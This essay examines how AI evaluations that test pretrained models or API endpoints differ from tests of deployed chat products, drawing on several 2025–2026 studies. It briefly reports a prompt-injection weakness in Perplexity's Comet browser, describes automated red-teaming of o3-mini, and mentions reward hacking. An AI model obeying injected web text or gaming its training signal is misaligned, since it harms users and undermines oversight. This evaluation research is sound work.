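# Base models and deployed systems in AI evaluation

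## What exactly is being tested: a model, an API or a product?

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI system a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as how many school mathematics problems the system solves. Others measure safety, such as how often it gives instructions for making a weapon when asked. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that these scores inform purchasing decisions and influence policy.

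Most of the systems concerned are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Researchers usually reach such a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another and receive replies. Most of the public instead uses a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The product combines a model with hidden instructions, filters, search tools, a memory of earlier conversations and software that selects which model will answer. People reporting on either tend to write that "the model" did something, but that term can refer to at least five different things, and a result about one may not hold for another.

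### Five things called "the model"

A company first trains a network on a very large body of text, only to predict the next fragment. The resulting *pretrained model* has learned a great deal about medicine and chemistry, but it has not been trained to answer people. Given a question about the dose of a medicine, it may well continue with a second question, as if the text were an exam paper.

The company then trains the network further, on examples of good replies and ratings of its attempts, until it follows instructions and turns down some requests. The resulting network is the *underlying model* of a product, meaning the product without the software around it. During training, the company saves copies of the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy is called a *checkpoint*, and two checkpoints can share a public name but behave differently.

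Some companies also keep a *helpful-only model*, an internal version that they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it to find out what the model could do for a determined wrongdoer if its refusals failed. Refusal training, filters and account monitoring are all *safeguards*, or measures against harmful use. A *pre-mitigation* test runs without the safeguards and a *post-mitigation* test runs with them.

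An *API endpoint* is an address, with a model's name attached, to which a programmer's software sends requests. Two names can give access to similar abilities. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 list Claude Fable 5.2 alongside Claude Mythos 5.2, which offers the same capabilities only to verified organisations. The *deployed system*, or product, is what a user interacts with on a screen.

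In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "component" for each element that shapes a system's behaviour and "application" for the whole system that serves the user. They warn that the line between the two depends on the observer. For example, a programmer who calls a content-moderation service sees a single component, while the firm that runs it sees a stack of models, filters and review queues.

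"Base model" is the most confusing of these terms. Strictly, it means the pretrained model, but people discussing products very often use it loosely to mean the underlying model, including its refusal training. We can learn almost nothing about ChatGPT by testing how often a pretrained model refuses dangerous requests, because the company has not yet trained that model to refuse. From here on, "base model" is used in the loose sense and "pretrained model" in the strict one.

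### One question through a chat product

Suppose a parent asks a chat app how much ibuprofen they can give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. Wang and colleagues, who compared chat interfaces with APIs, divide the software between the question and the answer into nine layers, from handling the input to rendering the reply. Companies do not publish the full sequence, so the order here is a reconstruction, and some steps may run in parallel or more than once.

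The first difference is the information stored in a user's account. A parent may have told the app months ago that their child has a kidney problem, or asked it to keep answers short, and the product can give the model this information along with the question. In an API test, the model receives only the text that the tester sends, so a tester who wants to simulate a parent with a history has to write that history.

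Next, the app selects a model. In ChatGPT, the choice depends on the user's plan and the "thinking level" set in the menu. As of November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a parent on the free plan gets GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. A subscriber who picks GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at most levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest. Someone who uses up an allowance may continue with another model. ChatGPT can also switch models for safety, according to an October 2026 version of the same help page. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had announced tests of a system that might send single messages to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced his statement. A parent in distress and a calm one could therefore get answers from different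 models.

In an API test, the tester names the model in the request, so the test leaves out how the product selects a model. This gives the tester more control, but the parent on the free plan can learn very little from a score for GPT-6 Astra. The models available through the API and in ChatGPT also don't always match. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change to the API at that time.

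The product places a *system prompt* before the parent's words. This is a set of instructions from the company or an application builder that the user usually does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to provide up-to-date information and encourage habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, where requests have no system prompt unless the tester adds one. Testers can paste in the prompt that Anthropic publishes, but that version is used only in some chats with web search turned off, so it may not match the one in the parent's app.

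An *input filter* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores a request for risk before the main model handles it. It will normally let a dose question through but may block a question about growing a pathogen. An API test still includes some input filters. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for programmers, describes a classifier that sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk. The test misses any filter that exists only in the app, and any that a developer would have added, for instance with the free moderation service described in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

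The product may then search the web. With a hospital's dosing page in its input the model has only to copy the figure correctly; without one it depends on what it retained from training. Chat products can start a search unprompted, whereas a model behind an API has no tools until a programmer supplies them. To compare like with like, Wang and colleagues switched tools off in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini offered no such switch, so they put an instruction not to search in front of each question, which is a request and not a guarantee. (Software that goes further, and lets a model keep notes, divide up a task and act in several steps, goes by the name of *scaffold* or *harness*.)

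The underlying model then writes the reply. An API test is meant to keep this step, though the settings may differ from the app's. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and another setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The company fixes these settings in the app, but a tester can change many of them through the API. Because the choice of words is partly random, a model may give the right dose one time and a wrong one the next. *Test-retest agreement* measures how often two runs of a question give the same result, whether right or wrong.

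The weights may differ as well. Wang and colleagues paired "GPT 5.4 Thinking" in ChatGPT's menu with the API name gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, the closest documented match, but could not verify that both used the same checkpoint. One model name can cover more than one version. OpenAI has released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned specifically for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, 9to5Mac reported. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reports that in an internal test on medical, legal and financial prompts, replies with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with this version than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. The parent asked this kind of question, but the figure applies only to that version, not to everything called GPT-5.6 Sol.

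An *output filter* checks the reply before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra checks on some of these requests in ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the API. A check can delay a reply or withhold it, and if the reply is withheld, the user may see a notice such as "This content can't be shown". An ordinary dose question should not trigger these checks. For questions that do, a test through the API still includes OpenAI's own checks and leaves out only what the app adds.

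The last difference is the display. With GPT-6, ChatGPT can combine text with visuals and interactive elements, so the parent might get a table of weights and doses where the API would return a block of text. Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from the chat replies so that they could score chat and API replies with the same procedure. That is the right way to count correct answers, but only a test of the product with human participants could show whether the parent would notice a warning at the foot of the table.

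### The API is a system too

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) observes that much of the scaffolding and many of the guardrails in apps such as ChatGPT may be missing when a developer uses the API, where safety becomes the developer's responsibility. But the API doesn't give access to the bare model either, because it has layers of its own. A test from early 2025 encountered one of them.

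In January 2025, before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues tested a beta version of it (*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, 2025). The group, from two Spanish universities, had early access under OpenAI's programme for outside safety testers. It used its own tool, ASTRAL, in which one language model writes dangerous requests, the model under test replies, and another language model judges the replies. ASTRAL combines 14 subjects, such as terrorism, self-harm and privacy violations, with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, making 420 combinations. Its fullest version also searches recent news for material. The team sent 10,080 requests. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, marked each outcome safe, unsafe or unknown. The researchers checked by hand everything it had not marked safe and confirmed 87 unsafe replies.

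For many of the requests, however, the API returned an error citing a policy violation instead of a reply from o3-mini. The team's counts add up to 4,491 such errors, or about 45% of all requests. The researchers conjectured that something like a firewall, which they could not control, was blocking these requests before they reached the model. They scored every blocked request as safe, and therefore described their assessment as one "at the system level of the entire OpenAI's API", rather than of o3-mini alone.

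For the API as it stood in those weeks, the 87 unsafe replies that the testers caught amount to 0.9% of requests. The true rate may be higher, because the testers did not reread the replies that GPT-3.5 had passed as safe. For the model, dividing 87 by the 5,589 requests that apparently reached it gives 1.6%. That figure is also uncertain, because the filter presumably did not stop requests at random. The data do not show whether it removed the most blatant requests, which a well-trained model would have refused anyway, or some that o3-mini would have answered.

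The problem is worse for comparisons between models. On the first 3,780 requests, ASTRAL had found 752 unsafe replies from GPT-3.5, 166 from GPT-4 and 215 from GPT-4o, while the team confirmed 32 from o3-mini. Unlike o3-mini, the earlier models had triggered no policy errors. The drop therefore reflects an unknown mix of a safer model and a new filter in front of it, and the testers named the filter as a possible reason.

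*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) compares o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the largest their hardware could manage, on their own server, so no company's filter was involved. On the same 1,260 requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave 151 unsafe replies (12.0%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). But OpenAI's API had blocked 565 of the requests to o3-mini. The filter could in principle account for the whole difference, if it stopped the requests on which DeepSeek-R1 went wrong. It probably doesn't, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o had also done better than DeepSeek-R1 without such a filter. Still, the paper compares a model, DeepSeek-R1, with a system, o3-mini plus OpenAI's filter. That may be the right comparison for a programmer choosing between the two as they come, but it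 doesn't show which company trained the safer model.

The testers did not know whether the block would survive into the public release, and advised OpenAI to rerun the stopped requests if it did not. Later evidence suggests that such blocks became normal. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from August 2025, a programmer posted the public API's raw response to a GPT-5 request, an error stating that the prompt had been flagged under the usage policy. This is one user's report, but it is consistent with OpenAI's documentation. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI can also temporarily revoke access over suspicious cybersecurity traffic and return a special error code. It treats these API safeguards as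 separate from the ones in its products. A safety tester who sends thousands of dangerous requests looks much like the customers these rules are meant to catch. Unless the tester has an arrangement with OpenAI, the system under test may change partway through the run.

*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed separate audits for companies that provide models, the models themselves, and the applications built on them. An API does not fit well into either of the last two categories, because it includes more than the model but is not a finished application. The table therefore gives APIs their own row and distinguishes between running a model directly from its weights and reaching it through a company's servers.

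| Object | Who can reach it | Question that a test of it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | The company; anyone with the hardware, if the weights are public | What has the network learned from predicting text? |
| Helpful-only model | Company staff and any outside testers they admit | What could the model do for a wrongdoer if it did not refuse? |
| Underlying model, run from its weights | The company; anyone with the hardware, if the weights are public | How does the finished model behave with no software around it? |
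| API endpoint | Programmers with an account; for some endpoints, only verified organisations | What will an application builder receive, the company's own checks included? |
| Deployed product | Members of the public, within the limits of their plan and country | What does a person with this account and these settings get on this date? |

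## How much published research tests models rather than products?

Most published research appears to test models, but the evidence is indirect. A direct count would record whether each paper in a large sample of safety papers tested a pretrained model, an API endpoint or a finished product. None of the four closest surveys reports what share of safety papers test products. They cover the topics of papers, the safety information that companies release about their products, the age of the models that academics test, and the kinds of audit in the literature.

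### The topics of safety papers

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They sorted the papers by title and abstract with help from OpenAI's o3-mini, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies' research was concentrated in alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and in testing and evaluation, and most of it concerned models before release.

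Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, weighted by authors' affiliations (a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI). That is 4% of the companies' 1,527 papers and 6% of the universities' 3,578.

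These are shares of all the generative AI papers in the sample, not of safety research alone. The team classified only 26% of the papers that matched the medical words as safety papers, and 18% of those that matched the finance words.

The percentages count papers that match search terms, whether or not those papers test products. The medical terms included "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a trial of a live chatbot whose abstract mentions only patients and nurses. A paper on reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the signal that trains it, would match even if nobody outside the laboratory had used the model.

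A footnote in the paper gives a more relevant estimate. The team asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with issues after deployment. The answers ranged from about 15% to 35%. Both models left many papers unclassified, and when the researchers pushed Claude to choose, it classified most of its remaining papers as pre-deployment. The working definition, supplied by o3, required logs of real use, a study with users or live monitoring. Wang and colleagues tested products without doing any of these, by putting benchmark questions to chat apps. The range suggests that tests before deployment are more common, but it is too rough to support a more exact claim.

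Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports in which companies describe their tests of a new model or product. This omission particularly affects the company figures. For example, a count of research papers would miss OpenAI's safety tests of ChatGPT Agent, which appear in a system card. The team suspects that companies publish so little on deployment because of commercial incentives, but a count of papers is not enough to determine whether this is true.

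### What companies disclose about finished products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on company documents, which a count of research papers leaves out. It covers 30 agents, meaning products that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, as they stood on 31 December 2025. From 95 candidates, the team selected general-purpose products with many users or an important developer behind them. Twelve were chat applications, such as ChatGPT Agent, five were browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

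For each product the team filled in 45 fields, eight of them under the heading of safety, evaluation and impact. These eight cover:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which confines the agent to a sealed-off computing environment
- the types of risk that the developer evaluated
- the developer's own safety results
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark scores
- programmes for reporting security flaws
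- known incidents

The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, which covered 30 products with eight fields each. Business platforms had the most gaps, with no information for 66% of their fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

Some gaps do not reflect a missing safety test. Benchmark scores mostly concern capability, and a blank under known incidents may mean only that nobody has reported one. It is more telling that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and that the team could document outside testing for only three. By contrast, nine products had scores on capability benchmarks.

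Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety reports. Staufer and colleagues still told their annotators not to count an evaluation of the underlying model alone as an evaluation of the agent, and their case studies help show why.

HubSpot's Breeze lets a business set up an agent that runs on OpenAI's models and works mainly in the business's own databases. By default, a person must approve the agent's actions, but an agent that starts automatically when some data changes can work in the background without approval. OpenAI can publish a safety report showing how often the model refuses harmful requests, but readers can't work out from it how likely a Breeze agent is to alter the wrong customer record, because that also depends on permissions, triggers and approval settings that HubSpot and its customer control.

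In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser, could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, a weakness called prompt injection. The risk depends partly on how easily such text can fool the underlying model, and partly on what the browser can then do, including which of the user's connected services it can reach. Perplexity has published research on defences against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

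A report on the model is still useful. So many products depend on three model families that a flaw in one model may affect many products, and evaluators can look for it in one place. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but they object to buyers and regulators treating the model's report as assurance about the whole product.

Staufer and colleagues count four products with a system card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. In the detailed entry for Claude Code, the fields for risks and internal results both refer to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model. Elsewhere in the paper, they list only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. The count is therefore two or four, depending on whether a section about agents in a model's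 system card is enough. Even a dedicated card may not describe the product as people use it, because it may omit either the pre-mitigation or the post-mitigation results.

These figures cover only what companies disclose, and a company may well test a product without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries; 23% responded in some form, and only four gave substantive comments. The selection also leaves out specialised products, such as agents for legal analysis, and internal systems that companies do not sell.

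### Old models and missing settings

Academic papers can also fail to reflect current products because they test a model that has since been overtaken. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first released in May and revised in September, measured how common this is. The audited papers concern capability rather than safety. Each one tests a named language model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reports a numerical result.

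The researchers searched OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, by keyword and found 112,303 candidate papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers. Using a separate sample, they estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in two broad subject areas.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and Gringras and Salahshoor treat 12 points as roughly one major generation of models.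 They also found that the gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when testing is assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse stated when they tested the models. For the rest, the researchers generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay lowered it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.52 points, or less than a third of a generation. Authors who record their dates may also take more care over which model they use, so this smaller gap may not hold for the other papers. The papers lag behind the best models under every assumption, but "almost a generation" is only one of the possible estimates.

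The researchers separately analyzed papers that tested a weaker member of a model family, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one was available. The median shortfall in these 4,014 papers was 12.63 points, but this figure also depends heavily on a single release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the database lists as released exactly 90 days apart, the maximum the study's rules allow. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which rules out the comparison and lowers the median to 8.54 points. Because the calculation included only papers for which a stronger sibling model was available, it measures the size of these shortfalls but not how common they are.

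A tested model's gap from the best model is also different from its gap from the product people use. Many people, like the parent on ChatGPT's free plan, use a cheaper model than the top-ranked one, so a paper that tests a second-tier model may describe their experience rather well. Gringras and Salahshoor planned a second comparison, against the best model within ten times the price of the cheapest, but did not run it because they did not have a price for every model on every date. That comparison would have come closer to the systems that ordinary users and small firms can afford.

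Some of the apparently outdated papers may have tested a newer product. The audit lists GPT-3.5 or something older as the main model in 810 papers from 2025, but only 174 of these explicitly name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest mention "ChatGPT" without a version, which the researchers' main rule treats as the GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023. By 2025 the ChatGPT app ran on later models, so a test of the app could therefore be recorded as a test of an old model. When the researchers assigned models by date instead, the overall median gap fell to 9.01 points, so the rule explains only a small part of the lag.

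Papers also leave out settings that would help readers identify what was tested. Of 1,044 abstracts on models with a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, only 2.2% stated whether the mode was on. The share was 21.2% in the full texts. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to any. After a correction for classification errors, 52.5% of all abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general.

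Gringras and Salahshoor propose a remedy, a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its core consists of three items:

- the exact version of the model
- the level of AI capability that the paper makes claims about, which should match the model tested
- whether the model used reasoning, if it can

They estimate that these would take about two sentences in most papers. Someone who tests through a chat app may be unable to complete the first item, because the name in the app's menu may not identify a checkpoint.

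Reporting is better in some journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that 96.9% gave the model's version and 50.9% gave the date of the queries. But only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access, one of the settings most likely to differ between a chat product and a plain API request. Without such details, it would be hard to count product tests directly, even by reading thousands of methods sections. If a paper names its subject only as "ChatGPT", a reader may be unable to tell whether the researchers used the app or the API.

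According to Gringras and Salahshoor, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 articles that evaluate language models in clinical medicine, of which 19, or about 0.4%, were prospective randomised trials. In such a trial, participants are randomly assigned to get the system or not. The figure shows how rarely researchers measure effects on people under controlled conditions, but not how often they test products. They can test a product much more simply, by putting a list of questions to a chat app, and they can run a trial with software built for the purpose.

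### The layers in between

Dividing research into tests of models and tests of products hides a gap between the two. Neumann and Singh surveyed audits of language models and found that most test either general models or complete applications. The audits of general models use standard benchmarks, for instance of knowledge, reasoning or bias. Those of applications test a system for a particular purpose, through user studies, simulated tasks or checks of legal compliance. Fewer audits examine the system prompts, filters, retrieval systems and stored preferences that turn a model into an application.

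Neumann and Singh cite work on system prompts, safety guardrails and methods of compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. Such studies mostly change one part of the system and hold the others fixed. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of that part, but it misses problems that arise only when several parts interact.

Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental-health chatbot for staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and the system adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a reply to fit that plan. The employee's passing remark about stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

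Each part in this invented case could pass its own test, because the database retrieved relevant messages, the classifier responded to alarming text, and the model followed the plan. A benchmark for the language model would not reveal the problem, because the error came earlier. A test of the whole application might reveal it, but the tester would see only an employee's remark and an excessive response. To find the cause, someone would have to trace the message through parts that may belong to different companies.

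Neumann and Singh describe their survey as brief and give no counts, so it can't show how large the gap is. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their database that addressed moderation and filtering practices, which also suggests a gap. Their count covers only 11 institutions, ends in March 2025, and doesn't measure research on retrieval or memory. The gap in the Agent Index was also widest for business platforms, where the developer and its customer each control some of these layers and neither sees all of the other's work.

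## Why do companies and academics test the model instead of the product?

Academics mostly test models because an API gives them control and lets them ask thousands of questions quickly. Companies have different reasons, since they can access their own products far more easily than any outsider can. They sell one model in many forms, and those forms aren't settled when they have to decide whether to release the model.

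### Control, repetition and comparison

To test whether a system prompt makes a model more biased, a researcher can send the same 200 questions through the API with and without the prompt, at the same temperature. In a chat app, the researcher cannot remove the company's own system prompt from either run.

It takes a lot of work to get even partial control over a chat app. Wang and colleagues opened 11 new accounts with three companies, gave all the accounts at each company the same settings and subscription, and sent every request from one network. They started each run in a fresh browser profile and each question in a new chat. Their software waited until every session had its question ready, then submitted them all within seconds, so that an update would not fall between the two halves of a comparison. Still, they could not rule out that a company was running an A/B test, in which some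 users get a different version without knowing it.

This is a good reason to use an API to study the model or the effect of a single setting, but a poor reason to use one to study the product, because hidden prompts and unannounced experiments are part of what users get.

Tests of the model are also easier to repeat. When an API name ends in a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, other researchers know which version to request if they want to rerun a test. The app's menu doesn't show dated versions, and the company can change the app's prompt or filters without notice. But some API names are no more precise than the menu. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant under the name gpt-5.3-chat-latest, as did Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, a comparison of ChatGPT with OpenAI's API. The word "latest" suggests that OpenAI can switch the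 name to a newer version. Companies also withdraw old models, including dated ones, so only a model with public weights is certain to be available in five years.

Researchers also want to compare their results with earlier ones. A score of 88% on a bias test means little without other models' scores on the same questions. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) credits benchmarks and leaderboards with getting AI researchers to pursue shared directions, although it considers static benchmarks a poor guide to how deployed systems behave. If earlier researchers used the API and a new team uses the app, the team can't tell whether a lower score comes from the model or from the app. This is a good reason to keep using the API, but it means that later tests leave out whatever the first ones did.

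### How long a test through a chat app takes

API tests can be expensive. A single run of Stanford's HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in API fees, according to Weidinger and colleagues. The models with public weights took another 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. A chat app subscription costs little, and testing the app mainly takes time.

Wang and colleagues started from six well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, which together contain 28,659 questions. They wanted to run each question five times, but sent no more than 150 queries in any three hours, to respect the companies' limits and avoid looking like a bot. To make the audit feasible, they used Metabench, a selection of the 858 most informative questions.

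| | Full suite | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 28,659 | 858 |
| Queries for five runs | 143,295 | 4,290 |
| Three-hour periods needed, at 150 queries each | 955.3 | 28.6 |
| Total time, running day and night | 119 days | 3.6 days |

A researcher using one account would need 119 days to finish the full suite, and the company might well replace the model before then. If the company's limits apply to each account separately, using five accounts at once would shorten the test to about 24 days.

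In practice, a test takes longer than this. Wang and colleagues added three more benchmarks, which brought the total to 1,458 questions per system. At the same rate, five runs take just over six days. They collected their data from 6 March to 24 May 2026, about 11 weeks. They tested different models and benchmarks at different times, so they did not spend all of those weeks waiting, but they had to pause for two hours whenever they hit a company's rate limit.

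Another drawback of the short version is that researchers can't compare their results directly with published scores, and that comparison was one of the reasons for using a standard benchmark. Wang and colleagues use the short version to measure the difference between app and API on a fixed set of questions, and do not claim to recover the scores that the full benchmarks would give.

Smaller tests are manageable. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions per benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in accuracy, roughly that between 90% and 83%. They took 401 questions from two benchmarks and asked each one three times with web search and three times without it. Within one week, they collected 2,406 replies from ChatGPT and as many from the API.

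Time is a more serious obstacle when testing for rare failures, which matter a great deal in safety research. Suppose a chat app gives a dangerous reply to one request in 1,000. A tester who sends 858 independent requests has a 42% chance of seeing no dangerous replies. Sending about 3,000 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would take two and a half days at Wang and colleagues' pace. But a tester would need to send about 23,500 requests to each of two apps, at 20 days per app, to distinguish one that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails twice in 1,000, by the usual statistical standards.

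Cost is a good reason not to run whole leaderboards or precise comparisons of rare failures through chat apps, but it doesn't justify making a claim about ChatGPT without first checking it with a few hundred questions in the app.

### What the terms of service may forbid

Companies' terms of service may restrict automated use of their websites, even for research. Wang and colleagues warn anyone who wants to repeat their audit about this, but they still published their software and advised users to keep the request rate low and comply with the terms and the law. Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in and sent their questions through rotating proxies, so the requests came from changing internet addresses. A company trying to keep out bots would have trouble telling such a study from the traffic it wants to block.

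Legitimate large-scale access to chatbots is hard to get. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) examined when Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini refused questions in ten languages about the 2024 European and American elections. It explains that to run large automated tests of a chatbot, researchers must either get special research access, which was rare, or build their own software to operate the website and collect the answers, which is expensive.

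They also tested by hand, typing each prompt into a new conversation in a private browser window. At one minute per question, a person could ask 200 questions three times each in ten hours, and a rule against automation would not prevent this. The terms of service therefore limit the size of a product test more than they prevent one. The terms probably have a larger effect on which questions researchers choose to study. Encarnación and colleagues argue that researchers come to treat the API as a good enough substitute because the app is harder to measure. They want developers or governments to provide stable facilities for testing both. Developers could do this fairly easily, since they write the terms.

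### Why companies start with the model

A company can hardly test every setup in which people will use its model. A hypothetical chat app with three subscription plans, four thinking levels, and switches for web search and memory has 48 combinations of settings, not counting languages or the contents of a user's memory. Business customers add system prompts and tools that the company has never seen. If the company finds a flaw in the model itself, it can fix the flaw for all of these setups at once.

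This is a strong reason to test the model first but a weaker reason to test only the model, because the company can see from its own records which few combinations most people use and could test those too.

Timing is another reason. Before a company sells access to a model, it has to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon, and the app's instructions and filters may still be changing then. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to simulating aircraft before anyone flies them and studying medicines in the laboratory before patients take them. A developer who finds a danger early can deal with it more cheaply and with less harm.

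But the same comparison shows why early tests are not enough. Weidinger and colleagues recount how an American database of adverse events helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Some effects appear only when many people use a product in ways nobody planned. Once an AI product is on sale, it has settings and users, so the company can no longer say it is too early to test.

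Companies also test models without their usual safeguards, to learn the worst that a determined wrongdoer could do with them.

The last reason is marketing. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies use static benchmarks in marketing materials for new models. A buyer choosing between three models wants to compare their results on the same test. If a company instead measured how often its app gives bad advice to distressed users, it would have no competitor's figure for comparison, and the result might only harm its reputation. Companies therefore have a reason to publish benchmark scores even if the scores don't describe their apps.

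### Do commercial incentives keep product research out of print?

Strauss and colleagues argue that economic incentives may stop companies from thoroughly researching their deployed products, or from publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation.

Companies do face legal risk. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers, and Strauss and colleagues count nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers. A published study showing that a company knew of such a harm could help plaintiffs in court. Companies' occasional disclosures also fit the claim, since according to Strauss and colleagues they deal almost entirely with malicious use. Anthropic, for example, reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud and for running networks of political bots. The wrongdoers in such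 reports are outsiders, whereas harm from ordinary, profitable use would reflect more on the company itself.

This is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that any company dropped or suppressed a particular study. In the counts by Strauss and colleagues, papers on high-stakes uses and risks were almost as rare at universities as at companies. Universities have no chatbot to protect, so commercial motives can't directly explain why they publish so few. Lack of data may explain it, since the companies hold the records of what users ask and how the products reply. Weidinger and colleagues cite another count, in which less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system. The whole field seems to neglect the product, and companies may do so for some of the same reasons as universities.

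Companies may also be doing this research and keeping it to themselves. Strauss and colleagues supply some of the evidence for this too, noting that companies revise their models in response to user feedback, that monitoring live systems has become an essential part of quality control, and that research findings increasingly stay inside the company. OpenAI's comparison of factual errors in ChatGPT, described earlier, came from an internal test, and OpenAI published it when the new version did better than the old one. This shows that at least one company runs such tests, but a single case can't show how many unfavourable results remain unpublished.

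The two explanations overlap, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep its research private. Companies may also want to avoid bad publicity, protect the private information in conversation records, or avoid publishing details of a filter's weaknesses that would help people get past it. They probably do a good deal of testing on their products, but nobody outside can say how much. If the research exists, regulators would only need to require companies to disclose it. If it doesn't, someone has to require or pay for it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers structured access to the technical records of deployed systems, probably with legal protection for those involved.

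### European rules: the model and the system

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. By these definitions, GPT-6 Sol is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

Stanusch and colleagues recount that the first draft of the EU AI Act classified AI by its intended use, which made it hard to regulate a technology with no fixed use. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models as ChatGPT spread. Articles 53 and 55 of the final Act set duties for the companies that provide these models, though Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A company covered by Article 55 therefore has a legal reason to assess its model, regardless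 of who builds products with it.

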